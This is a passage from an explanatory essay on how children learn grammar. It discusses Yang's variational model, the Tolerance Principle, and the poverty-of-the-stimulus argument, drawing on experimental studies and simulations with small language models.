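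Wexler would answer that these children have already set the parameter and are still learning something else. The Dutch counts support him on V2. About 39 per cent of the verbs counted were untensed where an adult would have used a tensed one, and Gibson and Wexler note that such errors become rarer with age. But the children nearly always put each verb in the right place for its form, so they weren't still learning V2. Wexler thinks children set all the basic word-order parameters by about 18 months. If so, we can't expect to see children setting them. That would answer the objection, but the model would lose its most distinctive prediction. It would also have to explain how such young children learn so quickly, which Wexler says no existing model has been shown to do.

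Because a single sentence can change a learner's grammar, there is another problem, which doesn't depend on when children learn. Suppose a child who has reached the correct English grammar hears *Here comes the bus*. This ordinary English sentence has the order Adv V S, which the SVO grammar in the table doesn't allow. One time in three she will try switching the subject parameter, and because the sentence then parses, she will move to VOS. A third of learners in VOS never get back to English, so each such sentence has a one in nine chance of leaving her permanently stuck. After ten of these sentences, spaced far enough apart for the others to return to English in between, about 69 per cent of children would be stuck.

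Gibson and Wexler recognized that misleading sentences could be a problem and suggested that a learner might respond only to patterns it hears often. But the learner would then have to track how often it hears each pattern, and they had designed the algorithm to need no memory of earlier sentences.

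## What changes when grammars are learned by probability?

In a triggering model, one misleading sentence can switch a parameter and leave a child stuck with the wrong grammar. In the variational model, which Yang set out in *Knowledge and Learning in Natural Language* (2002), the child has many grammars at once, each with its own probability, and a single sentence changes these probabilities only slightly. Yang wanted to explain why children's grammar changes gradually and why they learn some parts much later than others.

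With each sentence she hears, the child:

1. picks a grammar at random, with more probable grammars more likely to come up;
2. tries to analyse the sentence with that grammar;
3. makes the grammar more probable if this works and less probable if it doesn't.

She picks a grammar the same way when she speaks. If her English grammar has a probability of 70 per cent, she uses some other grammar for about three sentences in ten. The result will often still be good English. When it isn't, her error should be one that another human language allows.

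### A rule from the psychology of reward

Yang took the rule for changing the probabilities from the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller, who published it in the early 1950s as a general model of how people and animals learn from reward. Pearl cites experiments showing that ten-week-old babies already learn this way.

Suppose there are only two grammars, the target and a rival. Let *p* be the probability of the target and γ the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each change. If the child picks the target grammar, then:

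- if it can analyse the sentence, *p* rises by γ(1 − *p*);
- if it can't, *p* falls by γ*p*.

If the learner picks the rival grammar, *p* falls by γ*p* when that grammar succeeds and rises by γ(1 − *p*) when it fails. With γ at 0.01 and *p* at 0.5, one success for the target grammar raises *p* to 0.505.

Now suppose that the target can analyse every sentence and the rival fails on a share *c* of them. When a sentence fits both grammars, *p* rises if the child happens to pick the target and falls if she happens to pick the rival. On average these changes cancel out:

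p × γ(1 − p) − (1 − p) × γp = 0

When a sentence fits only the target, *p* rises by γ(1 − *p*) whichever grammar she picks, because either the target succeeds or the rival fails. Such sentences make up a share *c* of what she hears, so the average change per sentence is:

expected change in p = γc(1 − p)

Each sentence therefore shrinks the gap between *p* and 1 by a fraction γ*c* on average, so the gap halves after about 0.69/(γ*c*) sentences. If γ is 0.01, halving the gap takes about 280 sentences when the rival grammar fails on 25 per cent of them, and about 5,800 when it fails on 1.2 per cent.

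The child doesn't need to know *c* or keep count of anything. *A Formalist Perspective on Language Acquisition* (Yang, 2018) compares her to a mouse in a conditioning experiment, which doesn't have to calculate how often it gets food.

The learner also doesn't need any sentence that fits only the target grammar. Yang's example is Dutch, a verb-second language whose main clauses, in a simplified version, have three patterns: subject-verb-object, object-verb-subject, and an adverb followed by verb, subject and object. English allows the first pattern, the Amazonian language Hixkaryana the second, Irish the third, and Hebrew the first and third. Every Dutch sentence therefore fits at least one rival grammar, so a learner that waited for unambiguous sentences would learn nothing from this input. Yang's learner still arrives at the Dutch grammar, because each rival fails on some Dutch sentences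 and the Dutch grammar never does.

### What if the target grammar fails too?

Real speech contains slips, fixed phrases and sentences from other dialects, so even the right grammar will sometimes fail. If the target fails on a share *c₁* of sentences and the rival on a share *c₂*, the average change in *p* is γ[*c₂*(1 − *p*) − *c₁p*]. This is zero when:

p = c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)

If an ordinary subject-first grammar can't analyse one sentence in a hundred, such as *Here comes the bus*, and a subject-last grammar fails on 90 per cent of sentences, the probability of the subject-first grammar settles at about 99 per cent.

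Yang sees it as an advantage that learners can end up with a mixture of grammars. Adults often vary between two forms, and languages often change over generations in which speakers use both. *Stable variation in multidimensional competition* (2020) uses the same learning rule to study communities where several grammars are in use. *A bifurcation threshold for contact-induced language change* (2021) extends the rule to second-language learners by adding a bias against features they find difficult.

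But the formula makes an implausible prediction when evidence against the rival grammar is rare. English speakers sometimes omit the subject, as in *Seems good to me*. Suppose they do so in 0.3 per cent of sentences, and that only 1.2 per cent of sentences count against a grammar with optional subjects. The English grammar would then settle at a probability of 80 per cent. If the child left out half her subjects when using the other grammar, she would grow up omitting subjects in 10 per cent of all her sentences, over thirty times as often as her parents. She must somehow set casual omissions aside, and Yang listed how learners cope with such exceptions as a question for future research.

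### Does rarer evidence mean later learning?

All else being equal, children should take longer to set a parameter when fewer sentences count against the wrong value. Yang tested this by estimating how often such sentences occur in speech to children and comparing those frequencies with the ages at which children master each point of grammar. The last column below, which is not Yang's, gives the number of sentences it would take to halve the gap if γ were 0.01.

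| What the child learns | Evidence | Share of input | Age (years;months) | Sentences to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English puts question words first | Questions with *what*, *where* and so on | 25% | Very early | 280 |
| French puts tensed verbs before adverbs and *pas* ("not") | *Jean voit souvent Marie* ("Jean sees often Marie") | 7% | 1;8 | 1,000 |
| English requires subjects | *There is a toy on the floor* | 1.2% | 3;0 | 5,800 |
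| German and Dutch are verb-second | Object-verb-subject sentences | 1.2% | 3;0–3;2 | 5,800 |
| English does not repeat the question word | *Who do you think is right?* | 0.2% | After 4;0 | 35,000 |

The last row concerns what linguists call scope marking. German speakers can say *Wer glaubst du wer Recht hat?*, word for word "Who think you who right has?" Some English-speaking children produce sentences of this kind too, such as *Who do you think who is the box?*

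The order of the ages fits the model's prediction, but the model can't predict the ages themselves because nobody has measured γ independently. Dey and Sakas (2025), in *Performance and competence intertwined*, estimate that a child of professional parents hears about 5,600 utterances a day between the ages of two and three. At that rate, the gap for English subjects would halve in about a day if γ were 0.01. For *p* to rise from 0.5 to 0.95 between birth and the third birthday, γ would have to be about 0.00003.

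We should at least be able to check whether children need a similar number of informative sentences for each parameter. If we apply Dey and Sakas's estimates to all these children, then by the age of three, those learning English have heard about 67,000 informative sentences about subjects, and those learning Dutch or German have heard about as many on verb-second. French children have heard about 200,000 on verb placement by 20 months, and English-speaking children have heard about 16,000 on scope marking by the age of four.

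These figures are compatible with a threshold of about 67,000, even though they differ widely. French children place verbs correctly from the earliest age at which researchers can test them, so they may have needed far fewer than 200,000 examples, and many English-speaking children still make scope-marking errors after four. However, only the rows for subjects and verb-second combine a precise frequency with a reasonably firm age, and both have the same frequency and almost the same age. The table therefore supports the model less strongly than it first appears to.

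Wexler would also dispute the row for verb-second. He and David Poeppel found that tensed verbs in young children's German were overwhelmingly in second position, and concluded that the children had already learned the rule. Yang replies that a tensed verb in second position is weak evidence for this when the subject comes first, since English sentences like *Russell loves Mummy* have the same order. He also points to recordings of a Dutch child, Hein, in which about half the early sentences began with the verb. Yang attributes these to a grammar like that of Hebrew, the competing grammar that fails only on the rare object-first sentences. Some of these sentences may have been ordinary Dutch, however, since adults can drop a topic and say *Weet ik niet* ("Know I not") for "I don't know".

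A stronger test would change what children hear. Yang mentions programmes that try to help English-speaking children learn tense faster by having parents use more verbs with a visible ending, such as *walks*. If these work, they would show that informative sentences speed up learning, although most empiricist theories would predict that too.

### Why do English-speaking children leave out subjects?

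English-speaking two-year-olds say things like *Want cookies* and *Where going?* They leave out up to 30 per cent of their subjects, although nearly all the adult sentences they hear include a subject. Yang considers this a problem for any theory in which children simply reproduce the frequencies in their input.

The linguist Nina Hyams first proposed that English-speaking children who omit subjects have set a parameter wrongly and are using an Italian type of grammar. She later proposed that it was a Chinese type. Both languages allow speakers to omit subjects. But Italian and Chinese children of the same age omit far more subjects than English-speaking children do, and Chinese children also omit far more objects. English-speaking children's use of subjects also does not jump suddenly, though it should if they reset a parameter.

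In Yang's model, a child learning English uses each of several grammars some of the time. She soon rejects the Italian type, which relies on verb endings to identify a missing subject, because English verbs have few endings. The Chinese type lasts longer. It lets speakers omit a subject or object that is already the topic of conversation, but it also lets them include the subject, so most English sentences fit it. The evidence against it comes from sentences like *There is a toy on the floor*, where *there* refers to nothing. A language that required subjects only for their meaning would not need *there*.

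If this account is right, English-speaking children should omit objects and subjects in the same ratio as Chinese children. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese children omit 50 per cent of subjects and 20 per cent of objects. An English-speaking child who uses the Chinese type of grammar half the time should then omit 25 per cent of subjects and 10 per cent of objects. Both groups would have two missing objects for every five missing subjects. Yang found that the ratio was about the same in real children learning the two languages.

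A second prediction concerns questions. In Chinese, a speaker talking about John can say the equivalent of "Tomorrow, believes it will rain" to mean that John believes it will rain tomorrow. But the speaker can't grammatically say the equivalent of "Bill, believes is a spy" to mean that John believes Bill is a spy. Listeners identify the missing subject from the topic, and putting *Bill* first interferes with this, while putting *tomorrow* first does not. Brazilian Portuguese has the same restriction in questions. Speakers can omit the subject after *when* or *where*, but not after *whom* as the object.

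English-speaking children appear to follow this restriction too. Yang searched recordings of a boy called Adam and found 120 questions that began with a question word and lacked a subject. Of these, 114 asked about things like place, time or manner, as in *Where going?* Adam asked 215 questions about an object, such as *What are you doing?*, and only 6 lacked a subject.

The figures of 95 per cent and 2.8 per cent are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of the questions without subjects and the second is a share of the object questions. To compare the rates of omission, we would also need to know how many *where*, *when*, *why* and *how* questions Adam asked in total. The rates would be equal only if he had asked about 4,100 of them, 19 times as many as his object questions. That seems unlikely, so the difference in rates is probably real. It is also the best evidence for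 Yang's account, because Adam's parents were not giving him examples of where Chinese speakers may omit a subject.

### Short memories and misunderstood commands

The psychologists Paul Bloom and Virginia Valian propose instead that children already know English requires subjects but have trouble producing whole sentences. This would also explain why English-speaking children use more subjects than Italian-speaking children, since only the English speakers are trying to include them every time. Yang replies that a general difficulty with producing sentences should not affect *where* questions so much more than *what* questions.

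Robyn Orfitelli and Hyams (2012) tested comprehension, where difficulties in speaking shouldn't matter. According to Dey and Sakas, thirty children aged between two and a half and four watched stories and then judged a puppet's comments. Some comments had no subject, like *Play with blocks*, which an adult would normally take as a command. Children under three took such sentences as commands only 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise as statements. The figure was 64 per cent for children between three and three and a half, and about 90 per cent for the oldest group.

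The children accepted statements without subjects as well as producing them, which is hard to explain if their only problem is with speaking. Orfitelli and Hyams suggest that children, because of processing limits, mistake commands for statements and conclude from them that English subjects are optional.

Dey and Sakas simulated this with a version of Yang's learner. Commands make up about 16 per cent of what children hear before age two. If a child treated all of these as statements, and 1.2 per cent of sentences counted against optional subjects, then by the formula above she would settle on the English grammar only 7 per cent of the time.

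A more basic problem was that, in the artificial languages they used, English with optional subjects allows everything ordinary English allows, and more. The rival grammar therefore never fails on a sentence of ordinary English, so *c* and the expected change in *p* are both zero. This is the subset problem again, and the learner cannot solve it.

Yang suggested that a sentence that fits both grammars should count in favour of the smaller one. This made ordinary English learnable, but all 100 simulated children meant to learn the version of English with optional subjects got it wrong. Dey and Sakas then made the learner change its probabilities more when a sentence fitted only the larger grammar, and all 100 succeeded.

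They next gave 100 simulated children ordinary English that included misunderstood commands, and made the misunderstandings less common with age, as in the experiment. The probability of optional subjects started at 0.5, rose quickly to about 0.8 and then fell, much as children's omission of subjects eventually declines.

This shows that misunderstood commands could produce a stage of missing subjects, but it is weaker evidence that they do, because Dey and Sakas chose the learning rates by trial and error and took the decline in misunderstandings from the data on children. The simulation also doesn't explain why Adam omitted subjects mainly in *where* questions. Comparing families could help test the two explanations. If Dey and Sakas are right, children who hear fewer commands should stop omitting subjects earlier, while on Yang's account, children who hear more sentences with *there* should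 stop earlier.

### Can the learner handle many parameters?

Thirty parameters allow about a billion grammars, and a child could hardly store a probability for each one. Yang therefore gives each parameter a single probability, so the child needs only thirty. To pick a grammar, the child picks a value for every parameter. If the grammar succeeds, all its values become more probable, and if it fails, they all become less probable.

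A child therefore sometimes punishes the right value. For example, a child learning German might correctly choose to put question words first but wrongly choose a grammar without verb-second. When she hears *Das Buch kaufte Hans*, her grammar fails and both values become less probable, even though the sentence isn't a question. A wrong value can likewise become more probable when the grammar succeeds for unrelated reasons. With ten parameters, each with two equally probable values, she picks the right grammar only about once in a thousand sentences, so early rewards and punishments are a poor guide to which individual values are right.

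Yang hoped that such errors would average out. Some parameters don't interfere with others, and he assumed that grammars with more wrong values generally fail on more sentences. Under these conditions, the learner succeeded in his simulations, especially when it waited for several successes or failures before changing anything. But it could take unreasonably long if all the wrong grammars were equally good. Yang acknowledged that he had "only tentatively established" that the method works.

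Wexler objects that most papers on Yang's model don't specify a set of syntactic parameters and work out exactly what a learner would do with them. Sakas, Yang and Robert Berwick responded to this kind of concern in a 2017 paper, *Parameter setting is feasible*. They used the artificial languages with 13 parameters that Sakas and Fodor's group had built, and Yang (2018) reports that the learner reached the right grammar consistently and efficiently. He also cites a proof by Kenneth Straus that the model reaches the target grammar in the limit.

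But Dey and Sakas cite the same 2017 paper for the finding that the learner can't reliably learn languages when one is a subset of another. Their own remedy works only if the child knows which parameter values produce the larger language. This requirement makes the model less simple, and if the knowledge is innate, it adds to what Universal Grammar must contain.

### Which part is specific to language?

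Yang's model uses a general learning procedure, which picks an option by its probability and then rewards or punishes it. Yang (2018) points out that the options need not be innate, and that researchers have used the same procedure to model how children learn word meanings. The list of grammars is specific to language, as is whatever the child uses to decide whether a grammar can analyse a sentence. In the standard model, Universal Grammar supplies the list, which acts as a hard bias.

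The success of the learning procedure is therefore not evidence that parameters are innate. An empiricist could accept the procedure and claim that children build the competing grammars from what they hear.

Ben Ambridge, Julian Pine and Elena Lieven go further in *Child language acquisition: Why Universal Grammar doesn't help* (2014). They argue that even if a child has innate knowledge of grammar, it doesn't make learning her language easier. For example, a child born with the categories "noun" and "verb" still has to find out which words belong to each. She might use the words' meanings or the words that occur around them, but a procedure that could sort words this way might give her the categories without innate help.

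This is a serious problem for Yang's learner, which can't reward or punish a grammar until it has analysed a sentence, and so must already recognise subjects, verbs and objects. The model doesn't explain how the learner comes to recognise them. The argument is less effective against parameters themselves, because a child who has sorted all her words correctly still has to decide whether subjects are optional, and a short list of possibilities might help her.

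Some generative linguists have also given up the traditional idea of parameters. Dupre notes that Hagit Borer and others confine differences between languages to the properties of individual words, while Cedric Boeckx rejects parameters altogether and thinks children learn these differences from what they hear. Yang (2018) accepts that the theory of parameters is under review, and hopes that another of his principles, about rules with exceptions, can explain some of what parameters were meant to explain. But he argues that a theory of acquisition need not change every time linguistic theory does. English-speaking children, he says, omit subjects in the Chinese way without ever having heard it, whatever linguists call that pattern.

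Errors like these are better evidence for an innate list than the link between frequency and age, which most theories of learning would predict. But a child who says *Who do you think who is the box?* might be joining two questions she has often heard separately, rather than using a German type of grammar. Researchers could test this by looking for similar errors that no known language allows. If children make many of these, Yang's list can't be the whole explanation.

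## How do children learn rules that have exceptions?

English-speaking children have to learn that *walk* becomes *walked* but *go* becomes *went*. A parameter with one setting for "add *-ed*" and another for "don't" would be little help, because neither setting is right for English. Children are also unlikely to be born with a list of the hundred or more verbs that happen to be irregular in one language. Children also have to learn which patterns are productive, meaning that speakers extend them to new words, as they did when *google* became *googled*.

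The same problem comes up in syntax. English speakers say both *give Maria the ball* and *give the ball to Maria*, but only *I sacrificed a lamb to God*, not *I sacrificed God a lamb*. German nouns form their plurals with one of five endings (counting no ending as one), and none of them covers even half the nouns children hear.

### How many exceptions can a rule have?

Yang's answer, which he set out in full in 2016, is the Tolerance Principle. If a rule could apply to N of the words a child knows, and *e* of those words are exceptions, she will treat the rule as productive only if:

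e ≤ N / ln N

The limit is 9/2.197 ≈ 4.1 exceptions for nine words and 100/4.605 ≈ 21.7 for a hundred. Exceptions can therefore make up at most 44 per cent of a set of nine words, but only 21 per cent of a hundred and 14 per cent of a thousand.

In *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, Yang derives the formula from the time it takes to find the right form of a word. He assumes that speakers check a list of exceptions one at a time, starting with the most common, and apply the rule to a regular word only after going through all *e* exceptions. The alternative is to have no rule and list all *N* words. The child adopts whichever system is faster on average.

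The calculation assumes that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Searching a full list then takes N/H_N steps on average, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With a rule, the average is:

(e/N) × (e/H_e) + (1 − e/N) × e

The first term covers the exceptions, and the second covers the regular words, which take *e* steps each. For nine words, the full list takes 3.18 steps. A rule with four exceptions takes 3.08 and a rule with five takes 3.44, so the child should accept a rule with four exceptions but not five. Yang gets the simpler formula by replacing H_N with the natural logarithm of N, which is a rough approximation for short lists. For a hundred words, comparing the search times directly would allow 23 exceptions instead of 21.

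### Nine invented nouns

In *Testing the Tolerance Principle*, Schuler, Yang and Newport (2016) taught fifteen children aged five to eight and twenty adults a small language with nine invented nouns. In one version, five nouns formed their plural with *ka* and the other four each had their own ending. In the other, three nouns took *ka* and six were exceptions. After 72 sentences with pictures, participants had to give the plurals of six new nouns.

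| | 4 exceptions | 6 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Children's use of *ka* with new nouns | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| Adults' use of *ka* with new nouns | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Share of *ka* in the plurals they had heard | 75.0% | 58.3% |

Six of the seven children who learned the first version used *ka* on every new noun, but only one of the eight who learned the second version did. The others mostly left the new nouns without an ending. Adults used *ka* about as often as they had heard it. They had heard it often in both versions because the nouns that took *ka* were the most common.

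The children's results fit the principle, but they would also fit the simpler strategy of following the majority, since *ka* covered five of the nine nouns in one version and three in the other. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) describes an experiment by Rushen Shi and Emeryse Emond that helps separate the two explanations. In it, 14-month-olds heard 16 sentences, most of which followed a word-order rule. The principle's limit for 16 items is 5.77 exceptions. The infants extended the rule to new sentences when 11 of the 16 followed it (five exceptions), but not when 10 did (six exceptions), although 10 is still a majority.

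This result supports the formula better than it supports the search-time explanation. The infants heard all the sentences equally often. With equal frequencies, searching a list of 16 takes 8.5 steps on average, and a rule with six exceptions takes only about 5.1, so the infants should have adopted the rule in both conditions. The experiment with nouns has the opposite problem, because the *ka* nouns were the most common and listing all nine nouns would have been faster than checking four rarer exceptions before each *ka* noun. Yang acknowledges that his assumptions are almost never strictly true and that he doesn't know why the principle works so well.

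### Why do children say "breaked"?

Many children say *broke* or *came* correctly at first, then say *breaked* or *comed* for a while, and later return to the adult forms. On Yang's account, a child begins by memorising each past tense separately. Irregular verbs are common, so she learns many of them early. If she knows 15 irregular past tenses, she can't adopt the *-ed* rule until she knows 62 past tenses in all, the smallest number for which the limit on exceptions reaches 15. After that she uses *-ed* whenever she can't recall an irregular form, and errors like *breaked* fade as her memory of the exceptions improves.

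The adult rule passes the test. In five million words of speech to children, Yang found 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 were irregular, fewer than the limit of 147.

Children seldom make the opposite error of treating a regular verb as irregular. *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle* (Yang, 2023) cites estimates that children over-regularise 8 to 10 per cent of the time but extend irregular patterns only 0.2 per cent of the time. The principle accounts for this difference because no irregular pattern in English covers enough verbs to become a rule. Schuler and colleagues list eight verbs ending in *-ing* that children hear in the past tense. Only *sing*, *ring* and *spring* change to *-ang*, which leaves five exceptions when the limit is three. But a child who so far knows only *sing*, *ring* and *bring* has just one exception, so she might briefly say *brang*, as some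 children do.

The principle also offers an account of how children learn the pattern in *give Maria the ball*. Yang listed verbs that describe causing someone to have something. Of the 40 most common, 30 occur in this pattern and 10 don't, which is just within the limit of 10.8. Of the 50 most common, 16 don't, which is more than the limit of 12.8. Children should therefore overuse the pattern at first, with sentences such as *I delivered you pizzas*, and stop as they learn more verbs, even if nobody corrects them. They then have to memorise the verbs that allow the pattern or look for narrower classes of verbs in which it is productive.

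### A rule for 3 per cent of nouns

Germans add *-s* to new words such as *iPhone*, yet only 13 of the 458 nouns in Yang's sample of speech to children take this ending. In another count, the share is 4 per cent. The most common ending, *-(e)n*, has 286 exceptions in the sample, but a productive rule can have at most 74, so no ending is productive for German nouns as a whole.

When this happens, Yang's learner divides the words into groups and looks for a rule within each group. Nouns that end in an unstressed *e*, for instance, take *-n* without exception. Other rules depend on the final syllable or on gender. Yang explains that nouns covered by these rules no longer count as exceptions to *-s*, so a rare ending can become the default for the remaining nouns.

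In *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021), Belth, Payne, Yang and colleagues describe a program that searches for such groups automatically. They gave it samples of 400 nouns to simulate children with small vocabularies. Nearly all the simulated children learned the other endings, but only about 20 per cent learned *-s*. The data contained only eight nouns with that ending, while a German child in a diary study began to overuse *-s* when she knew about fifty. The principle can explain how a rare ending becomes productive, but the simulation doesn't show that this would reliably happen with a young child's vocabulary.

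### Can a neural network replace the rule?

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a neural network that learned to form English past tenses without explicit rules. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a critique in 1988 that helped start the past-tense debate. One side held that speakers have a rule for regular verbs and memorise the exceptions, while the other held that a single network of associations could handle both.

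In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) reopened the debate with a modern network. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022) reports that, in tests on real verbs it had not seen, the network overcame many of the problems Pinker and Prince had identified.

The network was less successful at predicting what people do with invented words. Belth and colleagues report that, for invented German nouns, its choices did not correlate with people's for any of the five endings, even after training on 8,700 words. Their own program learned from 400 words, and its choices correlated significantly with people's for four endings. In that test, however, the program had no information about gender, whereas the people had seen each noun with the neuter article *das*. When the program also treated the nouns as neuter, its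 correlations for the two most common endings were negative.

Friedman and colleagues tested the Tolerance Principle on BabyBERTa, a small language model designed to learn from about as much language as a child receives. They trained many copies on invented sentences with a word-order rule like the one the infants had learned, and varied the number of exceptions. Accuracy fell gradually as exceptions increased, with no significant drop at Yang's limit. Repetition also helped, although the principle predicts that only the number of different examples should matter. Models shown 4,000 sentences ten times each did about as well as models shown 10,000 sentences four times each.

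The models needed thousands of sentences, while infants in an earlier experiment had learned a similar rule from eight, each repeated four times. Experience may explain part of this gap, since the models began with random weights and the infants had already heard more than a year of speech. But the lack of a threshold is good evidence that this network does not learn rules the way the infants did.

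Networks can still learn some exceptions. Most English verbs that take an object have a passive, but speakers reject *Five days was lasted by the vacation*. *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (Leong and Linzen, 2023) found that GPT-2's probabilities closely matched people's judgments of such sentences. Verbs that occurred less often in the passive, relative to the active, tended to sound worse in it, but frequency could not explain how strongly people rejected the passive of certain verbs.

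### What would a Bayesian learner do?

A simple Bayesian learner treats productivity as a matter of degree. For Schuler's nouns, it might start by treating every possible rate of *ka* as equally probable, then count each noun once. If *k* of the N nouns take *ka*, the probability that a new noun does is (*k* + 1)/(N + 2), which is 55 per cent in the first version of the language and 36 per cent in the second. A learner that used *ka* at these rates would resemble the adults more than the children. A learner that always chose the most probable ending would say *ka* in both versions, because *ka* is still the most common ending when only three nouns take it.

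A more elaborate learner could compare two hypotheses, a rule with some exceptions and a separate entry for every noun. It might switch sharply between them, as children seem to, but the switching point would depend partly on its priors. Yang's formula has no such adjustable quantity, so it is easier to refute.

The Bayesian approach has an advantage with verbs like *donate*. Each time a child hears *donate the ball to Maria*, she has a little more reason to doubt *donate Maria the ball*, whereas Yang's calculation counts *donate* once, however often she hears it. Dupre and Yang share Scholz's worry about treating absence as evidence, but that worry applies mainly to learners that ignore how often they should expect to hear a form.

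### Who decides what to count?

Researchers who apply Yang's formula still have to decide which words belong in N and which are exceptions. *Understanding the roles of type and token frequency in usage-based linguistics* (Kapatsinski, 2023) discusses whether *stand* and *understand* are two examples of a past-tense pattern or one. Linguists usually count them as one, because anyone who knows *stood* can predict *understood*. If a recount of Yang's English sample added 24 irregular verbs, the *-ed* rule would fail.

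The linguist Adele Goldberg raised a similar problem with *pre-*, as in *pre-Watergate*. Children know many nouns that they have never heard with *pre-*, and if all of these were exceptions, nobody could learn the prefix. Yang replies that learning a word doesn't force a child to consider every way of using it. On his account, a child counts a verb towards the *-ed* rule only after hearing it in the past tense, and likewise doesn't count *truck* or *milk* for *pre-*. This is reasonable, but Yang does count verbs like *donate* against the pattern in *give Maria the ball* when children have heard them only in the pattern of *give the ball to Maria*. He needs a general criterion for when a form that children haven't heard counts against a rule.

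Dividing words into groups gives researchers further freedom, especially because the formula allows a larger share of exceptions in small groups. For five words the limit is 3.1 exceptions, so a pattern that only two of them follow would be productive. Yang answers that researchers must justify each division with independent evidence that children already know the relevant feature. For German, he cites findings that children make few gender errors and master gender before plurals.

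There is also some evidence that repetition matters. *Type and Token Frequency Jointly Drive Learning of Morphology* (Jarosz et al., 2025) found that both the number of different words and how often each occurred affected learning. But the participants were adults, and Yang accepts that adults respond to repetition in such experiments.

### What is left for innate knowledge?

Dupre uses partly regular patterns to argue against pure rationalism, the view that the environment only selects among structures the child already has. A trigger can change a parameter on its own, but in Yang's model, whether a child adopts a rule depends on the proportion of words that follow it, so her grammar reflects a pattern in her input. A pure rationalist would have to assume that children are born with a separate option for every narrow class of nouns or verbs that has its own rule.

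This argument requires only that children respond in some way to the balance of regular words and exceptions, whatever the exact formula, and the experiments give good evidence that they do. A rationalist could reply that irregular verbs belong to vocabulary, which everyone agrees children must learn. That reply is less convincing for *give Maria the ball*, which involves sentence structure.

Yang thinks the principle is probably domain-general rather than specific to language, and illustrates it with explorers on an island who find that seven of the first ten species they see eat plants. The three exceptions are within the limit of 4.3, so the explorers could assume that the next species eats plants too. But the experiments with children described here all used words or sentences, so they don't show whether children apply the same limit to animals or toys.

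Yang no longer thinks innate syntactic parameters are necessary, because children could learn differences in word order by applying the principle to the words they know. But they still need candidate rules to test. He assumes they never consider "crazy" ones, such as forming a question by moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. A child could use the principle to reject a rule with too many exceptions, but the principle doesn't explain why she would never consider a crazy one.

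## Do children's questions show that structure is known in advance?

The rule that Yang calls "crazy", forming a question by moving the first auxiliary verb, works for nearly every question a small child hears. *The man is tall* becomes *Is the man tall?* whether she moves the first auxiliary or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules differ when another auxiliary comes earlier, for example inside a relative clause, a clause that describes a noun. Take *Xian, who has been fired, has gone to Panama*:

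- Moving the main-clause auxiliary gives *Has Xian, who has been fired, gone to Panama?*
- Moving the first auxiliary gives *Has Xian, who been fired, has gone to Panama?*

The first-auxiliary rule is linear, because it depends only on the order of the words. The main-clause rule is structure-dependent, because the child has to treat *Xian, who has been fired* as a single phrase, whatever it contains. Chomsky made this the standard example of the poverty of the stimulus. Xiulin Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set the argument out in steps, which for questions run roughly as follows:

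1. A child has to find the right rule among several that fit simple questions.
2. What she hears contains too little evidence to eliminate the wrong ones.
3. She acquires the right rule anyway.
4. A purely general learning procedure would not reliably get her there from the same input.
5. She must therefore have biases specific to language.

Researchers have disputed every step after the first. The claim about general learning procedures is the hardest to establish, because one can always imagine a better learner than those tested so far.

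### What do children say?

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested thirty children aged three to five. They had each child ask a toy Jabba the Hutt questions, using prompts like *Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy*. Of the 168 questions the children produced, 39 contained an extra auxiliary, as in *Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?* Some children restarted halfway, as in *Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?* But no child said *Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?*, the form the linear rule produces.

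The questions with an extra auxiliary are ambiguous. Since both clauses contain *is*, a child might have copied either one to the front. Crain and Nakayama therefore tested ten of these children again, and concluded that children never try a linear rule. They had also considered a rule that moves the last auxiliary, which gives the right answer for all the sentences above. To exclude it, they included a sentence with the relative clause at the end. From *The dog is chasing the cat that is running*, that rule would produce *Is the dog is chasing the cat that running?*

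Crain and Nakayama could not rule out Steven Pinker's suggestion that children might form these questions correctly without a rule about main clauses. Relative clauses often contain information the listener already has, and children might simply avoid moving words out of clauses that contain such information. Crain and Nakayama guessed that children would also succeed with *Every boy who is tall is taught to play basketball*, where the relative clause need not refer to boys anyone has mentioned, but they did not test this prediction.

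The absence of errors matters because a linear rule would be hard to unlearn. A child who had adopted it and then heard *Is the man who is tall in the other room?* could add a second rule and keep the first. Children do persist in other mistakes, saying things like *Who deaded my kitty cat?* from about age three until at least seven.

Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, elicited more of these questions and found that children do occasionally make the error, which refutes the claim that they never do. Even at six or seven, only about 65 per cent of the children's complex questions were correct. But the occasional errors are weak evidence that children follow a linear rule, because a child who did so would make the error nearly every time. The experiments therefore give good evidence about which rule children use, but they don't show how children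 came to use it.

### How often do children hear the evidence?

In 2002 the linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz challenged the claim that children lack direct evidence. They found that the *Wall Street Journal* and works of literature contain sentences that distinguish the two rules, and argued that such sentences occur in speech to children too. They also pointed out that questions with words like *where* show how auxiliaries move. In *Where's the other dolly that was in here?*, the speaker moves the main clause's *is* past a relative clause containing *was*.

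Julie Legate and Charles Yang replied that only 14 of the 20,651 questions adults asked a girl called Nina, or 0.068 per cent, distinguished the rules, and all 14 were of the *where* type. They thought this far too few, because sentences showing that English requires subjects are nearly eighteen times as common, and children still take until about three to learn that.

The comparison assumes that children need about the same amount of evidence for both. The absolute numbers look more favorable to the empiricist. If a third of the 5,600 utterances a day in Dey and Sakas's estimate are questions, a child hears more than one informative question a day, and over a thousand by her third birthday. A Bayesian learner choosing between only these two rules could reject the linear one after a handful of examples, even allowing for speech errors.

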